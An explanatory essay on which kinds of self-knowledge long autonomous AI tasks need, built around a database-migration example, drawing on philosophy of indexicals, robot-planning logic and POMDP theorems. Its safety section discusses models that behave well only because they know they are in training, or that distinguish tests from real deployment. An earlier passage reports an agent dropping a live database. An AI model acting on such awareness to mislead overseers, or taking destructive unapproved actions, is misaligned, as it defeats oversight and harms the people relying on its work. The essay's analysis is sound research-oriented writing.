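# Which kinds of self-knowledge long autonomous AI tasks require

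## Five kinds of self-knowledge and what it means for a task to require one

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions with tools, sees the results and continues until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to write software, analyse data and administer computer systems, often for hours and sometimes for days, with no person watching each step. An agent may know several things about itself: what sort of system it is, which copy of that system it is, how far it has got, what it is allowed to do, and how likely it is to succeed. AI safety researchers usually call all of this situational awareness, which *Me, Myself, and AI*, the paper behind the Situational Awareness Dataset benchmark, defines as a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A model can describe how it was trained and still lose count of the files it has edited, so whether long tasks require self-knowledge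 has to be considered separately for each kind.

### Agents, harnesses and long tasks

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. The model only produces text. When that text includes a command, such as a database query, other software, which engineers call the harness, has to run the command and add the result to the text the model reads next. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, includes in the harness the control loop, the closed environment where tools run, the memory layer and the logic for retrying failed steps. The survey also finds that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

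The context window is the text a model can read at one time, including its instructions, recent actions and tool results. It has a hard limit, and the model's recall gets worse as the window fills. Each new session starts blank. In *Long-running Agents*, the engineer Osmani borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Two remedies are common. In compaction, the model summarises a nearly full window and the harness opens a new one containing the summary. In note-taking, the agent writes to a file outside the window and reads it back later. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the general approach as storing partly completed work in a lasting record outside the model, instead of in the temporary prompt a bare model would have to rely on.

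A long-horizon task has many dependent steps, often more than one context window can hold. Chen and colleagues measure the horizon by the number of sequential decisions the task requires. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements from an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time a human expert would need. Both measures describe the task, not how much text the model can read or whether the system remembers anything between sessions. A harness can get a model with a short context window through a long task by summarising heavily, and a system with a very large window may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

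### Moving a customer database

Suppose a firm asks an agent to move sixty tables of customer records from an old database to a new one. For each table, the agent writes a script that converts the old format into the new, tests it on a copy, runs it on the live records and compares the row counts. The job takes three days and fills several context windows.

The agent may know that a language model is a network trained on text, with a limited context window and a tendency to state falsehoods fluently. These are general facts about AI that can be found in a textbook, and an agent could know them without knowing that it is itself a language model.

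The agent may know whether its commands are going to the test copy or to the live records. This is self-locating knowledge, which also covers which model the agent is, and which copy and deployment it is running in. Whether the database is a test copy is a separate question from whether somebody staged the whole job to examine the agent. Firms rehearse on test copies without meaning to examine anyone, and an evaluator can build a fake firm whose "live" database looks entirely real.

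By the third day, the first day's actions are no longer in the agent's context window. The agent has kept up its state tracking if it still has a correct record of which tables are done, which remain, and how much time and money it has left.

The agent also needs to know whether it may delete the old records once it has copied them. This is permission knowledge, because it depends on what the firm has authorised. Trying the deletion would show only whether it is technically possible, since the database will accept it from anyone with the right credentials.

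Finally, one of the sixty tables holds thirty years of dates in a dozen formats. The agent's judgment of how likely it is to write a reliable script for that table, accurate or not, is a capability estimate. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which presents a benchmark for this sort of self-awareness, uses a coarser version. It divides the capabilities a task calls for into those in the model's own parameters and those that strictly require tools. Each subtask *s* gets an indicator, f(*s*), which is 1 if *s* needs any tool-dependent capability and 0 otherwise. For example, counting the rows in a live table gets a 1, and explaining what a date format means gets a 0. An agent could classify every step of the migration correctly and still misjudge its chance of finishing.

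A failure similar to the example occurred in July 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report about a Claude Opus 5 coding agent that was repairing the structure of a personal project's database. The agent ran a comparison command from a tool called Prisma. The command needs a disposable scratch database, but the agent gave it the live database's address instead, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer had granted the agent access to the live system, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The agent evidently had the credentials and could write the command, but failed to keep track of which database was which. This last point is inferred from the outcome, because the entry doesn't record what the agent took the address to be.

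### Kokotajlo's three terms

An older scheme, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote at the AI company OpenAI in July 2022 and published in *Self-Awareness* (2024), has three parts and was meant to lead to tests for each. He uses "self-knowledge" to mean third-person knowledge of the relevant facts about a particular model, such as that it is a neural network, how its makers trained it, and who is in charge of it. Introspection is knowing some of those facts directly rather than inferring them from training data or observation. Self-location connects a model's beliefs about the entity bearing its name to its own actions and expectations. If the model believes that this entity should do X, it does X, and if it believes that this entity is about to see Y, it expects Y. Treating the word "I" as a synonym for the name is not enough for self-location.

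One of his proposed tests illustrates the difference. A model's training text includes an interview in which an engineer says that the company's next model will learn from text where the phrase "redacted for privacy" replaces the details of anyone who asked for privacy. Elsewhere, one person mentions having asked for this. A model with self-knowledge alone could answer a question about what the company's next model should predict when it meets that person's address, while a model that also locates itself would start predicting the redaction phrase.

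To illustrate introspection, he imagines two models, BigBot and OmegaStar, of similar size and with nearly the same training data. Each takes a test and predicts which questions each model will get right. BigBot predicts its own results with 95% accuracy and OmegaStar's with 90%, while OmegaStar predicts both models' results equally well. The shared training data can hardly explain why BigBot predicts its own results better, so BigBot more likely has some direct access to its own knowledge.

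To show that the three come apart, Kokotajlo describes three hypothetical systems, each with two of them and almost none of the third.

OracleBot predicts text and has read a vast amount about language models, including itself. It has also developed internal connections that let it predict what researchers' instruments will find inside it, more accurately than it can for other models. So it has self-knowledge and introspection. But it has no concept of itself, and its picture of the world is like a detailed map with no "you are here" marker. If OracleBot were in charge of the migration, it could describe what the migration agent ought to do next, but that description would not lead it to act.

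HelperBot books flights and edits documents. It knows a good deal about HelperBot, and its training connected that knowledge to its own behavior by rewarding it for doing what HelperBot should do. It cannot introspect, because its jobs are short and it never needed to. It reads a request, some context and a list of the actions it has already taken, then takes the obvious next action. The list is a record of its progress that is kept outside HelperBot's own mind.

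GamerFriend is a hypothetical AI that plays video games and chats with the other players. It can locate itself and introspect. If a player mentions that the company now rewards longer conversations, it immediately becomes chattier. But its makers removed facts about neural networks, language models and the company from its training data, and it only vaguely understands even the difference between reality and a game world. If a system like GamerFriend could exist, an agent could act capably on information about itself while knowing hardly any general facts about AI.

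Kokotajlo's terms cover some of the five kinds better than others. For comparison, *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels: recognising oneself as an AI, distinguishing contexts such as evaluation and deployment, understanding one's training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future, and modelling one's own behaviour and limitations.

| Kind | In Kokotajlo's scheme | In *The Reasoning Trap* |
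| --- | --- | --- |
| General facts about AI | Raw material for self-knowledge | Understanding of training, in part |
| Self-locating knowledge | Self-location, plus facts about deployment that he counts as self-knowledge | Recognising oneself as an AI; telling contexts apart |
| State tracking | No term of its own; a match between believed and actual recent experience is one strand of the bridge | No level |
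| Permission knowledge | No term of its own; at most one of the model's "circumstances" | No level |
| Capability estimate | Self-knowledge, whether or not by introspection | Modelling one's own limitations |

Neither scheme has a proper place for knowing what is already done and what is off limits, the two things a database administrator would ask a new colleague about first. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer. It divides awareness into metacognition (monitoring and regulating one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Social awareness here includes understanding norms, which is at least related to knowing what is permitted.

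Introspection is not in the table's first column because it is a way of getting knowledge, not a kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) defines it as a means of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, and notes that people also learn about their minds by reading psychology or noticing patterns in their past behaviour. Similarly, the agent with the sixty tables could estimate its chance of success with the difficult one by an inner sense of confidence, by looking up how models like it score on similar work, or by trying the script on a hundred rows, and the estimate would be the same kind of knowledge each way. Under the encyclopedia's definition, introspection could tell the agent little about the migration. It covers only the agent's own mind, so it cannot reveal which database is live, and only the present or immediate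 past, so on day three it cannot reveal which tables the agent moved on day one.

### What "require" can mean

Kokotajlo makes claims of different strength about different parts of his scheme. He writes that self-location is necessary for applying self-knowledge to planning, whereas introspection merely seems useful for everyday agency. In conversation, either claim could be expressed as "agents need this". We can distinguish such claims by fixing a task, the tools available for it, and a success rate *r* that counts as good enough. Let K be a piece of knowledge, S(a, K) the share of attempts that agent a completes when K is available somewhere in the system, and S(a, no K) the share when it is not. Then "the task requires K" can mean any of the following.

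- No agent can succeed without K: S(a, no K) is below *r* for every possible agent, although some agent with K reaches *r*.
- A given agent fails without K: S(a, no K) is below *r* for that agent, and S(a, K) is not.
- K only helps: the agent reaches *r* either way, but does better with K, or does as well more cheaply.
- K is necessary for succeeding without overstepping: some agent reaches *r* without K, but not if only attempts free of unauthorised actions count.

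Whether a task requires a kind of self-knowledge can depend heavily on the reliability threshold *r*. Measurements of how long a task agents can handle often use a fixed threshold such as 50%. An agent that does not know which of two databases is live can guess and be right about half the time, so at that threshold it hardly needs to know. A firm with its customer records at stake would want reliability much closer to 100%, which the agent cannot reach by guessing.

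The tools matter as much, because they can remove an agent's need to know which tables it has already moved. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of Prisma that marks every database with its current version. Prisma stops a migration planned for a different starting point before it changes anything, and skips any step whose result already exists. With a tool like that, an agent could lose all memory of day one and run everything again without doing damage. Something still has to distinguish finished tables from unfinished ones (a theorem shows this for tasks of a certain form), but the database can do it.

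Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a clear example of how a task's requirements depend on the agent. The company's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early as it approached the end of its context window, so they changed the harness to give the model a fresh context periodically. When they used the same harness for the same kind of work with Sonnet's successor, Claude Opus 4.5, the model did not finish early and the resets were unnecessary.

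Overstepping gets its own entry because of how people specify tasks. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completion. For the migration, that might be "all records are in the new database and the counts match". An agent that deletes the old records without asking would meet this criterion, but the firm would object. If completion is the only measure, the agent doesn't need to know what it is permitted to do, and knowing may even slow it down, since stopping to ask takes time.

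### Where the knowledge sits

None of these senses specifies whether the model itself must have the knowledge. There are three places to put it, and *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026), a report on agents for acoustics research, clearly explains how two of them differ. Knowledge in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is part of the model and changes only with retraining. Knowledge in the context reaches the model as text during the run. The harness may insert it automatically, or the agent may have to decide to look it up.

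The third place is the harness in the wide sense, meaning any of the software around the model, and here the knowledge never reaches the model. Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents handles credentials this way. (Its engineers use "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls, and that loop never receives the credentials either.) The setup process builds the access token for a code repository into the working environment's connection, so the agent can send and receive code without handling the token. Credentials for other tools stay in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when the agent makes a call. The system as a whole acts on the knowledge, but the model could not disclose it even if someone tricked it into trying.

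*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for an elaborate personal assistant, supplies four of the five kinds of self-knowledge from outside the language model's weights. Its agent keeps an explicit model of itself and consults it before acting, but does not trust an entry merely because the language model wrote it. Identity and permissions come from signed files, task state from a scheduler, and capability estimates from benchmark results and past outcomes. The design shows that this arrangement is conceivable, but not that an agent built this way would finish the migration.

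When self-knowledge is supplied from outside, the model still has to apply it to itself. A line in the context reading "the migration agent may not delete old records" does nothing unless the model treats itself as the migration agent and acts accordingly, which is Kokotajlo's bridge. Only rules that the harness enforces, such as through a database account with no right to delete, work without that bridge.

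### What different kinds of evidence can show

A single agent that reliably finishes a task without K refutes the claim that no agent can succeed at it without K. Experiments and observation cannot establish the claim, because however many agents fail without K, a better one might succeed. Establishing it requires an argument that covers agents nobody has built.

Philosophers have made such arguments, based on an analysis of what it is to act at all. Thought experiments like OracleBot show only that two kinds of knowledge are conceptually distinct, not that training would ever produce one without the other. Theorems also apply to every agent, but only for tasks that fit their assumptions. A proof that an agent's memory must separate two situations usually doesn't specify whether that memory is in weights, a context window or a file.

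Controlled experiments are suited to testing the more modest claims. A researcher gives an agent the knowledge in some runs, withholds it in others, and compares the success rates. This comes close to measuring S(a, K) and S(a, no K) directly, for the models and tasks in the experiment. Working agents also provide evidence, because what their builders choose to supply is a fair sign of what helps with current models. But builders can keep a practice after the reason for it is gone, as happened with the context resets.

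Incident reports are vivid but hard to interpret, because they seldom include a count of similar jobs that went well and people disagree about the cause. Madden, who writes for the makers of Prisma, argues that when agents wipe databases, the tools are more at fault than the agents. The company has an interest in that explanation because it is launching a safer version of its tool, but the explanation is hard to dismiss when a single address in the wrong field was enough to empty a database.

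Even a careful test may fail to measure what it is meant to. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether the test measures the property in question, whether it covers the property's full scope, and whether the result carries over to real use. No study scored high on the last. For situational awareness, their verdict was "weakly implausible", meaning that the evidence tilted slightly against the models having it. The study with the strongest methods had a negative result, and two studies with positive results did not settle the matter, because a model that answers questions about itself correctly may only be repeating memorised text. Stricter scoring made the verdict "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it positive. The verdict also concerns systems from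 no later than mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models know. The concern about memorisation still applies. A quiz on which company built a model mostly tests one or two of the five kinds, and is weak evidence of whether the model could keep track of its progress in a three-day job.

### Why the answer matters for safety

Some of this knowledge would be just as useful to a model that wanted to mislead its overseers. Kokotajlo's notes give the central case, a model that behaves well in training because it understands that it is in training and knows what its trainers want to see. Such a model needs facts about how training works and the bridge that lets it apply them to itself. It does not need to know its own name; a correct description of its situation, recognised as its own, will do. *The Reasoning Trap* places the critical concern at the two highest of its levels, where a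 model reasons about its own future and predicts its own behaviour. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, makes a similar point about the ability to monitor and control one's internal states: it improves learning and decisions, and it also lets an agent hide its intentions. (Kokotajlo adds a complication. A system that knows what it really believes may find it harder to lie, as people sometimes do, so introspection might get in the way of deception.)

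Developers could try to leave out a kind of self-knowledge that long tasks do not require, as GamerFriend's makers did, and lose little. If the tasks do require it, removing it would severely impair the agent, so protection has to come from somewhere else. It also matters where the knowledge is stored, because a harness can supply a fact for one job and withhold it for the next, while a fact in the weights is present in every job the model does.

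Most of the self-knowledge the migration agent needs looks harmless as far as deception is concerned. A list of finished tables would be of little use for deceiving anyone, and the agent's overseers want it to know that it may not delete old records. Knowing whether it is working on the test copy or the live database is more problematic. The agent needs this knowledge because a mistake may delete the firm's customer records, but it could use the same signs that identify a real database to infer that the job is not a test and that its actions now have consequences they lacked during testing.

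## What philosophy and logic say an agent must know about itself to act

Suppose the migration agent opens its notes on the third day and reads, "The migration agent left one table half converted." The sentence is true, and it is about the agent reading it. Whether the agent repairs the table depends on whether it recognizes that the sentence is about itself. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1960s. In the 1980s and 1990s, a few computer scientists put the same problem into formal logic to work out what a robot has to know before it can carry out a plan.

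### Perry's shopper and Lewis's gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Finally he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe something new, which he would express as "I am making a mess."

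Perry tries to replace the "I" in "I am making a mess" and finds no substitute that explains why he stops. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes that he is John Perry, which brings the "I" back in. Any other description of him has the same problem. Even a belief about the right person may not make him stop. Perry imagines a mirror at each end of the aisle and supposes that he sees a messy shopper in them without recognising himself. He could point and truly say, "He is making a mess," but he would push his cart faster to catch the man.

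Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry gives two more examples in which indexicals seem essential. A professor knows that a meeting starts at noon, but at noon he sits still until he realises that it starts now. Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook could agree on every sentence in it and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

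Perry's solution is to distinguish what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. Perry and a bystander can both believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the "I am making a mess" state. That state predicts what people will do, because everyone in it looks in their own cart, even though each has a belief about a different person.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Since they have no facts left to learn, Lewis concludes that they lack some other kind of knowledge. A god who found out that he lived on the tallest mountain would be ascribing a property to himself. Philosophers call such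 attitudes *de se*, meaning "about oneself".

People rarely get stuck like Lewis's two gods, who know every fact about their world but not which god they are, because people can look around. Lewis borrows from Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who has read a biography of himself without recognising its subject. Reading alone will never tell him who he is. But if the books convince him that exactly one person in the world is seeing what he now sees, and that this person is Lingens, he can work out who he is. He needs some first-personal knowledge to start from, and he gets it from perception.

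### Whether action needs an "I" at all

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that an agent needs first-person beliefs to act, in their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) and in a follow-up, *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017). Suppose someone is about to shoot François, and he ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes his belief "I am François." Cappelen and Dever leave that belief out and say that François ducks because he wants François to be safe and believes that François is in danger and will be safe if François ducks.

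Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that every explanation of an action is incomplete without a first-personal attitude. As a counterexample, they describe a mechanism they call the action inventory. An agent forms many intentions in the third person, and it has a limited range of actions it can perform. When an intention matches an action in that range, the agent acts. Otherwise the intention has no effect. François can make François duck, so his intention that François duck leads him to duck. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that people work this way, but their argument needs only one possible agent that does.

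Another of their agents is Jeeve Stobs, a chief executive too distracted to know where he is or where his beer is. When he says "Beer!", an assistant finds one and brings it to him. If he became too distracted even to call for help, the assistants could monitor his brain and act on what he wants. Stobs does not need to know where he is, though the assistants may need to know where they are.

Sceptics also argue that Perry's cases arise because explanations of action are sensitive to names in general. Someone who fears Mr Hyde and doesn't know that he is Dr Jekyll will run from Hyde but shake hands with Jekyll, and no "I" is involved. Morgan (2023) credits this argument to Cappelen and Dever and to Ofra Magidor, and illustrates it with the category of mammals native to Wyoming or France, which have important things in common, but only those that all mammals share.

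In *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), Magidor mainly argues against Lewis's view that self-locating attitudes force philosophers to revise their general account of belief. Andreas Stokke separates that issue from whether intentional action requires self-locating thoughts. One could agree with Magidor about belief and still hold that agents need such thoughts to act. Only the question about action bears on what long tasks require.

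The best answer to Cappelen and Dever is that their examples work only because something connects the name "François" to one particular body, whether it is the wiring of the inventory or, for Stobs, a staff of assistants. Without that connection, the belief that François is in danger would lead nobody to act. So the examples show that the connection need not be one of the agent's beliefs, but not that a system can do without it. The wiring also covers only some names. If François hears that the man nearest the window is in danger, he still has to work out that he is that man. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that essential indexicals do exist in the sense he originally meant.

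Kapitan, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also objects to Cappelen and Dever's account of a person using a fax machine. They say the person needs to think only about the buttons and their objective positions, though they grant that the person must somehow have information about where the buttons are relative to his or her body. Kapitan answers that the person still relies on perspective, since nobody could find the buttons except by direction and distance from their own body. He also argues that a person who chooses between two courses of action must intend an action of their own. This second argument is less convincing, because a planner could compare "the agent runs the script" with "the agent asks first" entirely in the third person.

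### What a robot must know to pick up a block

An agent can have a plan that is certain to work and still not know enough to carry it out. In *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (2000), Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues imagine two doors, one leading to a treasure and the other to a monster. The plan "go through the door to the treasure" cannot fail, but an agent that doesn't know which door that is cannot carry it out. If one door has a window, the agent can look through it first to find out which door to take.

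In 1980, Robert Moore gave an influential account of the knowledge that plans require. On his account, an agent can achieve a goal by an action if it knows what the action is, that it can do the action, and that doing it will achieve the goal. The first condition excludes someone who plans to open a safe by "dialling the combination" without knowing the numbers. In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), Lespérance and Levesque object that Moore's account, and a later one by Leora Morgenstern, ignore the robot's point of view and therefore demand too much. A robot would have to know in objective terms which thing it was acting on, or where that thing was, and Moore's account would even require it to know in objective terms who it was.

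Their alternative builds on Lespérance's *A Formal Account of Self-Knowledge and Action* (1989). It describes each possibility by a world *w*, an agent *a* in that world, and a time *t*. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every possibility the agent cannot rule out. These possibilities can differ in any of the three items, so an agent can be unsure who it is or what time it is, as well as what the world is like. Each of Lewis's gods, for example, is left with two possibilities with the same *w* but different *a*. An agent *can* achieve a goal by a basic action if it knows which action that is and knows that doing it now must achieve the goal.

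The robot in their examples operates on a grid. It can move forward one square, turn, sense whether an object is on its own square and what shape the object is, and pick up or put down an object. It can pick up an object whenever one is on its square and it is holding nothing.

In their first case, suppose the robot and a block are both at square (3, 5). The robot knows that it is holding nothing and that there is a block at (3, 5), but for all it knows, it could be at (8, 1). If it is at (3, 5), picking up will get the block, but if it is at (8, 1), it might get nothing. The robot therefore doesn't know that picking up will work, so by the definition it lacks the ability, even though it is standing over the block.

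Now suppose the robot knows only that there is a block *here* and that it is holding nothing. It may not know whether "here" is (3, 5) or (8, 1), but there is a block on its square in every possibility it cannot rule out. Picking up works in all of them, so the robot has the ability. It also has the ability if it knows that the block is one square ahead. Moving forward changes its own position by one square in the direction it is facing and leaves the block where it is, so the robot then knows that the block is here and can pick it up. It doesn't need to know its coordinates or compass heading in either case.

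A robot on a grid can face the same problem as the shopper in Perry's supermarket example. A robot named ROB may know that there is a block where ROB is and still be unable to pick it up, because it doesn't know that it is ROB. Lespérance and Levesque prove that this sort of knowledge, which identifies the robot only by name, is neither sufficient nor necessary for ability.

They also admit that a robot does not need to know an object's relative position, as long as it has some procedure that will get it there. If it knows that the object is somewhere in the next few squares of its row, it can move and sense until it finds the object. Lespérance and colleagues later gave the example of an agent felling a tree without knowing how many chops it will take. If the agent can check whether the tree is down, it can alternate between checking and chopping until the tree falls, and it only has to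 remember which of the two it did last. If it cannot check, it can never know that it has finished. *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995), a longer treatment by Lespérance and Levesque, concludes that the knowledge needed for action is generally indexical, not objective.

### Finding oneself on a map

Maps are an exception, because they give positions objectively. Suppose the robot is holding nothing and has a map showing the world's only pyramid at (3, 5). The robot is at (3, 5) but doesn't know it, so it can't yet use the map to get anywhere. When it senses a pyramid on its own square, it can conclude from the map that it is at (3, 5). Lespérance and Levesque prove that a robot in this situation can always find out where it is by sensing. It can find its heading in a similar way, from objects whose directions from one another it knows, and then use the map to reach other places.

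Lingens could get out of his predicament this way, but only if the landmark is unique. If there were two pyramids, sensing one would leave the robot with two possible locations and no way to choose between them.

### Ismail's alternative

Haythem Ismail, in *Now* (2012), agrees that rational action needs something indexical but argues that it doesn't belong in the agent's stored beliefs. A stored sentence such as "it is raining now" may become false as time passes, so the agent would have to keep rewriting what it knows. Lespérance and Levesque had suggested giving each moment a fixed name and updating only the one sentence that says which moment is now. Ismail objects that the agent would still have to erase a belief at every clock tick, and that it would need special rules for reasoning about equality.

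In Ismail's design, the stored beliefs contain no indexicals. They contain the symbol *I*, but only one agent uses these beliefs, so *I* always refers to that agent and works like an ordinary name, except that it has a special role in action. "Now" is a variable in a lower layer, which handles perception and movement. Standing instructions of the form "whenever this is true, do that" connect the beliefs to action, and the system checks whether their conditions hold at the moment the variable currently refers to.

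Ismail works through the supermarket case with an agent that has the instruction "whenever *I* is messy, fix it". At first the agent has no belief about any mess, and does nothing. Then it learns that the author of a certain philosophy article is making a mess, and still does nothing. Finally it learns that *I* is that author. It infers that *I* is messy now, and the instruction takes effect.

Ismail's version has much in common with Cappelen and Dever's inventory, since both rely on a name and machinery that treats that name specially. Ismail's version shows more clearly that the machinery works for only one name. The agent cannot use information that arrives under any other name until it learns that the two names refer to the same thing.

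Derek Ball's *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?* gives another reason to be wary of stored indexicals. To reason correctly, a computer program must distinguish symbols that stand for different things. If it stored every "that" as the same symbol, it would combine "that is a cat" with "that is a dog" and conclude that something is both. Ball infers that minds which work by computation cannot have indexical thoughts of the kind that would explain Perry's cases. This is a minority view, but an agent that writes notes to itself does risk making the mistake he describes.

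### The next table and the named deployment

The migration agent is in much the same position as Stobs. The harness runs the model's commands in the agent's own working environment, so the model doesn't have to specify whose environment that is. Most steps also need only relative knowledge, such as which table is next, what is in the current folder, or what the last command returned. An agent could convert the next table without knowing which company trained it, what its deployment is called, or how many copies of it are running.

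An agent can learn in relative terms whether a database is live. If a reliable warning that reads "this is the live database" appears when the agent connects, the agent knows what it needs to know about the database at the other end of that connection.

An agent needs to know its objective identity when outside information refers to it by name. Suppose the firm has a rule that deployment MIG-7 may not change the billing tables. Like the robot with the map, an agent that reads this rule needs a unique landmark, perhaps a command that prints the deployment's name, to tell whether the rule applies to it. The same is true of a rule that names a database. If the test copy contains exactly the same tables as the live database, the agent cannot tell from the tables which one it has opened.

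The firm could also have the harness do the translation, by selecting the rules that apply to each agent and presenting them as "you may not change the billing tables". The agent would then need to treat "you" as referring to itself, but would not need to know that it was MIG-7. Treating "you" this way is the link Kokotajlo describes between a model's beliefs about the entity bearing its name and its own behaviour.

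Notes are different because relative knowledge goes out of date. "This table is finished" and "two hours left" may be true when the agent writes them but misleading when a new session reads them the next day. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years with his belief states unchanged, so most of what he believes about himself is now false. An agent's notes should therefore give the table's name and the time of the deadline, and each new session has to work out how those relate to its situation. Over three days, objective names for tables are much more useful to the agent than an objective name for itself.

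### Ideal reasoners and trained models

Lespérance and Levesque assume that their robot never forgets what it knew and always knows which actions it has taken, so it doesn't need notes. This gives the robot much of the state tracking that a language model loses when its context window fills up. Because their proofs rely on these assumptions, they cannot show how much of that tracking a real agent could do without.

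Their definition of ability also requires a guarantee of success. The robot that doesn't know it is standing over the block would succeed if it tried to pick something up. An agent facing the two doors would find the treasure about half the time by guessing. So an agent that lacks an ability under this definition may still succeed, and its success rate may still meet the task's threshold.

The logic overstates what real agents can infer. Because it treats knowledge as a set of possibilities, its agents automatically know everything that follows from what they know. A robot that knows where the only pyramid is, and senses a pyramid, always concludes its own location. A language model might have the rule about MIG-7 and its own deployment name in the same context window and never connect them. Only testing can show how often that happens.

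Competent behaviour also doesn't show how a trained model connects information to action. An agent that reads a rule about MIG-7 and obeys it might have a first-personal belief of Perry's kind, an inventory like the one Cappelen and Dever describe, or a privileged symbol like Ismail's. All three would lead to the same behaviour in this case, and the arguments don't establish which of them training is likely to produce.

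The agents in these examples don't need to know what kind of thing they are. Perry could tidy up the sugar without knowing anything about human psychology, and ROB can pick up a block without knowing that it is a robot. This counts against any claim that an agent must know general facts about AI to act at all. It is weaker evidence on whether an agent must estimate its own capabilities, because Lespérance and Levesque assume that the robot's basic actions are always possible, so ROB never has to consider whether it can perform a step.

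## Theorems on what a competent agent must keep in memory

Lespérance and Levesque's robot never forgets anything. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) have worked for decades on how much of its past an agent can forget without performing worse. Until recently, most of their results described memory that is sufficient for good performance, but didn't establish whether an agent could do equally well with much less.

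### A summary that is good enough

The usual setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the previous state and the action. The agent then receives an observation that may reveal only part of the new state. Instead of storing its whole growing history of actions and observations, the agent can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in.

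Suppose the migration agent starts out 50% confident that it is connected to the live database, then finds a backup from the past hour. If 80% of live databases and 20% of test copies have such a backup, Bayes' rule raises the agent's confidence to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%. The agent can forget the backup and keep only this number, because it can update the number in the same way when it finds the next clue. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Åström (1965) with the result that belief states are sufficient for optimal control. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* describes the belief state as capturing all the past information "that is useful for action selection".

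This does not show that an agent needs a belief state. A full belief state about which of the sixty tables are finished would assign a probability to each of 2^60 combinations, more than a billion billion. An agent that always works in alphabetical order needs only the name of the last table it finished. If the same action were best in every state, the agent would need no memory. Computing a belief state also requires a model of how the world works. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) treats this as a limitation and studies agents that act on a different internal state, which they can update without such a model.

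To prove that an agent needs some piece of memory, one has to show that every agent without it does worse.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made an early attempt at such a proof, the good regulator theorem, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They call a regulator successful if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, measured by entropy. Their theorem is that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same event in the system with the same action. Its actions are therefore a function of what the system does, and they call such a function a model of the system.

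That is a very weak sense of "model", since the function may assign the same action to every event. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models even in this sense, though they call these regulators "unnecessarily complex". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has seen on any mathematics paper.

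*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator. Whenever an agent keeps itself and its surroundings within some set of acceptable states, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses things. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door, and an observer can interpret it as having a single belief that never changes. So neither theorem shows that a successful agent must remember anything in particular.

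### Competence at long goals implies a model of the environment

Requiring competence at many different goals gives a more informative result. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that sees the full state of a finite world. The world's rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other. Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The paper proves that anyone who can query this agent can estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

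The method is to give the agent either-or goals. For example, an agent might have to run a script a hundred times and choose beforehand whether it wins if the script fails at most *k* times or if it fails more than *k* times. If the script fails about 10% of the time, a competent agent will choose "more than *k*" for small values of *k* and switch to "at most *k*" at around ten. The switching point therefore reveals the failure rate, even if the agent never states it.

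For a transition with true probability *P*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *P* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.14 for *n* = 11 and 0.045 for *n* = 101. Longer goals therefore require greater precision. Richens and colleagues show that goals about the very next state require none, by constructing an agent that is optimal at all of them even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

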